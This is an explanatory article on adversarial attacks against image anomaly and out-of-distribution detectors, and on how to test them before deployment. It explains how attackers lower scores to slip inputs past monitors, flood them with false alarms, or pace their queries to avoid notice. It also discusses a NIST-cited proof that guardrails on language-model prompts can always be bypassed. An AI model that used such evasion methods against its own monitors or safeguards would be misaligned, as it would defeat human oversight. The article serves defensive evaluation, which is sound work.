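Factories use PatchCore, a close relative of the nearest-neighbour detector. It stores features of small patches from pictures of good products and flags a product whose patch features are too far from the stored ones. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) considers a factory that inspects 50,000 images a day, and reports that deployed detectors lose accuracy over time. It proposes letting an expert correct mistakes by editing the stored features directly.

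PatchCore is also easy to attack if someone can alter the digital image. *PatchGuard* (2025) reports that a version of PatchCore adapted for adversarial settings scored 92.3 out of 100 on ordinary images but 14.3 under a 1,000-step PGD attack at 8/255. With a camera fixed above a production line, gaining access to the images as they pass from the camera to the computer would be harder than computing the changes to make to them.

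### What an attack does to a day's alarms

Suppose a system receives 10,000 ordinary inputs and 20 OOD inputs a day. Its false alarm rate is 5%, and it normally catches 19 of the 20 OOD inputs. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

On a normal day, 10,000 ordinary inputs cause 500 alarms. If an attacker alters 1,000 of those inputs so that they cross the threshold, the other 9,000 still cause about 450 alarms, for a total of about 1,450. The attack adds about 950 alarms instead of 1,000 because about 50 of the altered inputs would have been flagged anyway.

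| Situation | False alarms | OOD inputs caught | Share of alarms that are OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 500 | 19 of 20 | 3.7% |
| Score-raising attack on 1,000 ordinary inputs | 1,450 | 19 of 20 | 1.3% |
| Score-lowering attack on all OOD inputs | 500 | 0 of 20 | 0% |

Even without an attack, more than 96% of the alarms are false. Under the score-raising attack, staff who can review only 500 alarms, chosen at random, see only six or seven of the 19 OOD inputs the detector caught. Reviewing the highest scores first might make this worse, since an attacker who can choose the scores can put the altered inputs at the top of the list. Raising the threshold to reduce the workload would let more OOD inputs through.

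The two attacks differ in how easy they are to notice. If inputs are independent, the daily number of false alarms has a standard deviation of about 22. An extra 950 alarms would stand out immediately, but a drop of 19 would look like ordinary variation, and so would a small score-raising attack that gets 20 particular people's documents rejected.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024), co-written by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, combines OOD detection with a method from manufacturing that tracks a measurement over time and raises an alert when it leaves its normal range. This works well for detecting drift, such as when a new scanner raises hundreds of scores. In the example above, however, the alarm count would not reveal an attack that lowers scores.

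To find disguised inputs, staff also have to check some of the inputs that the detector *accepted*. Under the score-lowering attack, 20 of the roughly 9,520 inputs accepted each day are OOD. Checking 100 at random each day has about a 19% chance of catching at least one on a given day, and an 88% chance over ten days if the attack continues. These checks work only if a person can recognize an OOD input by looking at it.

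The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the system does next. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) points out that a simple fallback, such as landing a drone, can create new hazards. Its controller adjusts the vehicle's normal behaviour so that a safe recovery remains possible, and it accounts for the monitor's error rates. A score-raising attack could force a drone without such a controller to land somewhere dangerous.

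### What limits a real attacker

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), the latest version, is a draft from November 9, 2026 that is open for comments until December 18. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on "agentic" systems. The March 2025 edition has a detailed chapter on predictive models, which include image classifiers (NIST, 2025).

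In the 2025 edition's terms, a score-lowering attack is an "integrity violation", because it makes the system produce the wrong result. A large score-raising attack looks more like an "availability breakdown", which stops other people from getting timely and reliable service. The edition discusses small input changes mainly under integrity, so someone who follows its headings when assessing risk could easily overlook alarm flooding.

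Attackers often know less than most of the experiments assume. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical kind. It uses "gray-box" for cases between black-box and white-box, such as when an attacker knows the network but not its training data.

Many feature-statistics detectors belong in this middle group because they use public networks. The eye-surgery detector takes its features from a standard pretrained classifier, so an attacker who guessed the classifier would lack only the means, covariances and threshold. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) studies industrial detectors that compare features from unmodified pretrained networks with stored normal examples. It trains a small network to approximate the nearest-neighbour score, then uses that network's gradients for the attack. If the operator has trained a private network, the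 attacker has to rely on attacks transferring from another network, which worked much less well in the tests described earlier.

An attacker can also learn about a system by submitting inputs to it. NIST reports that recent black-box methods can fool classifiers with typically fewer than 1,000 queries. Some of these methods need the model's confidence scores and others need only its final labels, so hiding the OOD score makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Limiting queries per account helps only if the attacker can't open many accounts.

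Queries can also expose the attacker. If an attacker sends 1,000 test inputs in one day and the detector flags half of them, the 500 extra alarms would double the usual number of false alarms in the example above. Spreading the inputs over 50 days would add only ten alarms a day.

Yoon and colleagues' search through ordinary changes is one black-box attack on OOD detectors. *ATOM* (2020), the preprint that introduced the defence of that name, describes another, which applies common corruptions to OOD pictures and needs only the detector's outputs. Azizmalayeri and colleagues altered pictures to attack other detectors, then tested those pictures on their own detector, ATD. The attacks transferred poorly, but this doesn't show that ATD would resist an attacker who could query it.

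JPEG compression can also interfere with an attack because it discards some fine detail. Fort's low-resolution test suggests that attacks can depend heavily on such detail. But an attacker who knows which compression the system uses can account for it when calculating the change to the image. PNG files, which AT-CXR accepts, preserve every pixel value. Operators should therefore count compression as a protection only if they have tested the system against attacks that account for it.

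Attacks are harder when the input comes from a camera, because the attacker has to change a physical object and can't control the distance, angle, lighting or camera. Researchers have still fooled classifiers this way, and NIST's examples include printed glasses frames that fool face recognition and stickers that fool a road-sign classifier. In *Patch of Invisibility* (2023), natural-looking patches designed without access to the network's internals fooled several systems that locate objects in pictures.

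None of these attacks had to keep an OOD score low. There seems to be no published physical attack on a feature-statistics OOD detector, so the evidence is limited. A patch that lowers the score might be hard to make, because the patch itself could be unusual enough to raise it. Raising the score may require no calculation, since covering part of the lens or splashing mud on a sign could be enough. The detector would then correctly flag the image, but the system would still stop working.

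Real attackers may not use gradients either. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of fake websites, which sent human analysts the inputs it was uncertain about. Among 4,600 of these inputs, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. The sample included only uncertain inputs, so it can't show how many attacks, simple or sophisticated, the detector missed.

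### What a deployment test should report

An adversarial test of a deployed detector should use the complete system, including its file formats, resizing and threshold. It should report the false alarm rate when attacks raise the scores of in-distribution inputs and, separately, the share of OOD inputs caught when attacks lower their scores. Both should be measured at the threshold the system will use. Operators can't tell from an AUROC computed with both kinds of input under attack whether to prepare for false alarms or missed OOD inputs.

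At least one attack in each direction should be adaptive. NIST notes that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences that researchers had tested against weak attackers. The test report should therefore state what the attacker knew, which score the attack targeted, whether its gradient included the preprocessing, and how many steps and random starts it used. Lorenz and colleagues' view that detectors need not withstand adaptive attacks is defensible for a camera that only staff can reach, but not for a system that accepts files from strangers.

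The test should measure performance over a range of budgets, starting from zero, because one budget doesn't show how performance changes as the budget grows. The resulting curve also helps to check the attack. With no limit on the change, an attacker can replace an OOD picture with an in-distribution one, so a score-lowering attack should eventually succeed almost every time. If the curve levels off well before that, the attack has probably stalled. The test also needs enough pictures, because an attack that fails on all 100 test pictures could still succeed on about 3% of all such pictures.

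The threshold should come from in-distribution pictures that were not used to train the network or compute the detector's statistics. Haroush and colleagues' guarantee requires such pictures, and it holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 1,000 held-out pictures and a target of 5%, the actual false alarm rate will usually be between about 3.7% and 6.4%, or 370 to 640 alarms a day in the example above. Medical datasets are often much smaller. González and colleagues had 39 in-distribution test scans, 5% of which is about two scans.

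A threshold that works at first can also become unreliable. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) cites a newer industrial benchmark that emphasizes how hard it is to maintain thresholds when factory conditions change. Operators should therefore repeat the calibration after replacing a camera or scanner, and regularly even if nothing obvious has changed.

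The evaluation of a detector that uses several layers should include results for each layer as well as for the combined score. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) added synthetic artefacts to medical images and found that the best layer for the Mahalanobis score depended on the type of artefact, with no layer or combination of layers best for all types. A layer that detects an attack on its neighbours may also fail once the attacker targets it too. The evaluation should therefore include attacks on individual layers and on the combined score.

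### NIST's case for continuous monitoring

A detector that passes these tests may still fail against a later attack. NIST (2026) argued that organizations should keep monitoring and updating their AI systems instead of treating security as "one and done." It based this argument on a mathematical proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025).

The proof is about guardrails that decide which text prompts a language model may answer. A *checker* is a procedure that confirms a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. The main theorem is that no checker can confirm every true statement about the forbidden prompts. The proof uses an unconfirmable statement of the form "every algorithm that outputs $x$ is of length greater than $n$", where $x$ is a forbidden prompt. This follows a 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Another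 theorem extends the result to prompts of limited length.

NIST's conclusion that some prompt can always get past any finite set of guardrails goes further than the theorem. A checker may recognize that a prompt is forbidden even if it cannot prove how long a program must be to output that prompt. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would be useless, but no prompt would get past it. NIST's conclusion may well be true of *useful* guardrails, but the long record of successful attacks is better evidence for it than the theorem is.

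The theorem also doesn't cover small changes to images, perturbation budgets or OOD scores, although Vassilev lists anomaly and drift detection as guardrails. It therefore doesn't show that an attacker can fool every OOD detector within a given budget. Bitterwolf and colleagues' certificates prove that, for some images and budgets, an attacker can't make the network confident.

NIST's practical advice doesn't depend on the proof. NIST recommends that red teams keep looking for new attacks, that developers update the guardrails to counter those attacks, and that organizations limit the damage from successful attacks and recover quickly. The advice to keep testing also applies to monitors that read a language model's internal activations.

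An OOD detector is harder to update than a list of forbidden prompts. Blocking one altered picture achieves little if the attacker can rerun the attack to make another. Recomputing the means and covariances from recent inputs helps the detector adapt to a new scanner, but it also lets an attacker influence them. If staff mistake manipulated pictures for normal ones and add them to the reference data, the detector may learn to accept similar pictures. The same could happen when a factory expert edits PatchCore's stored features. Operators can reduce this risk by having someone check new reference pictures and by comparing every update with an older, verified set.
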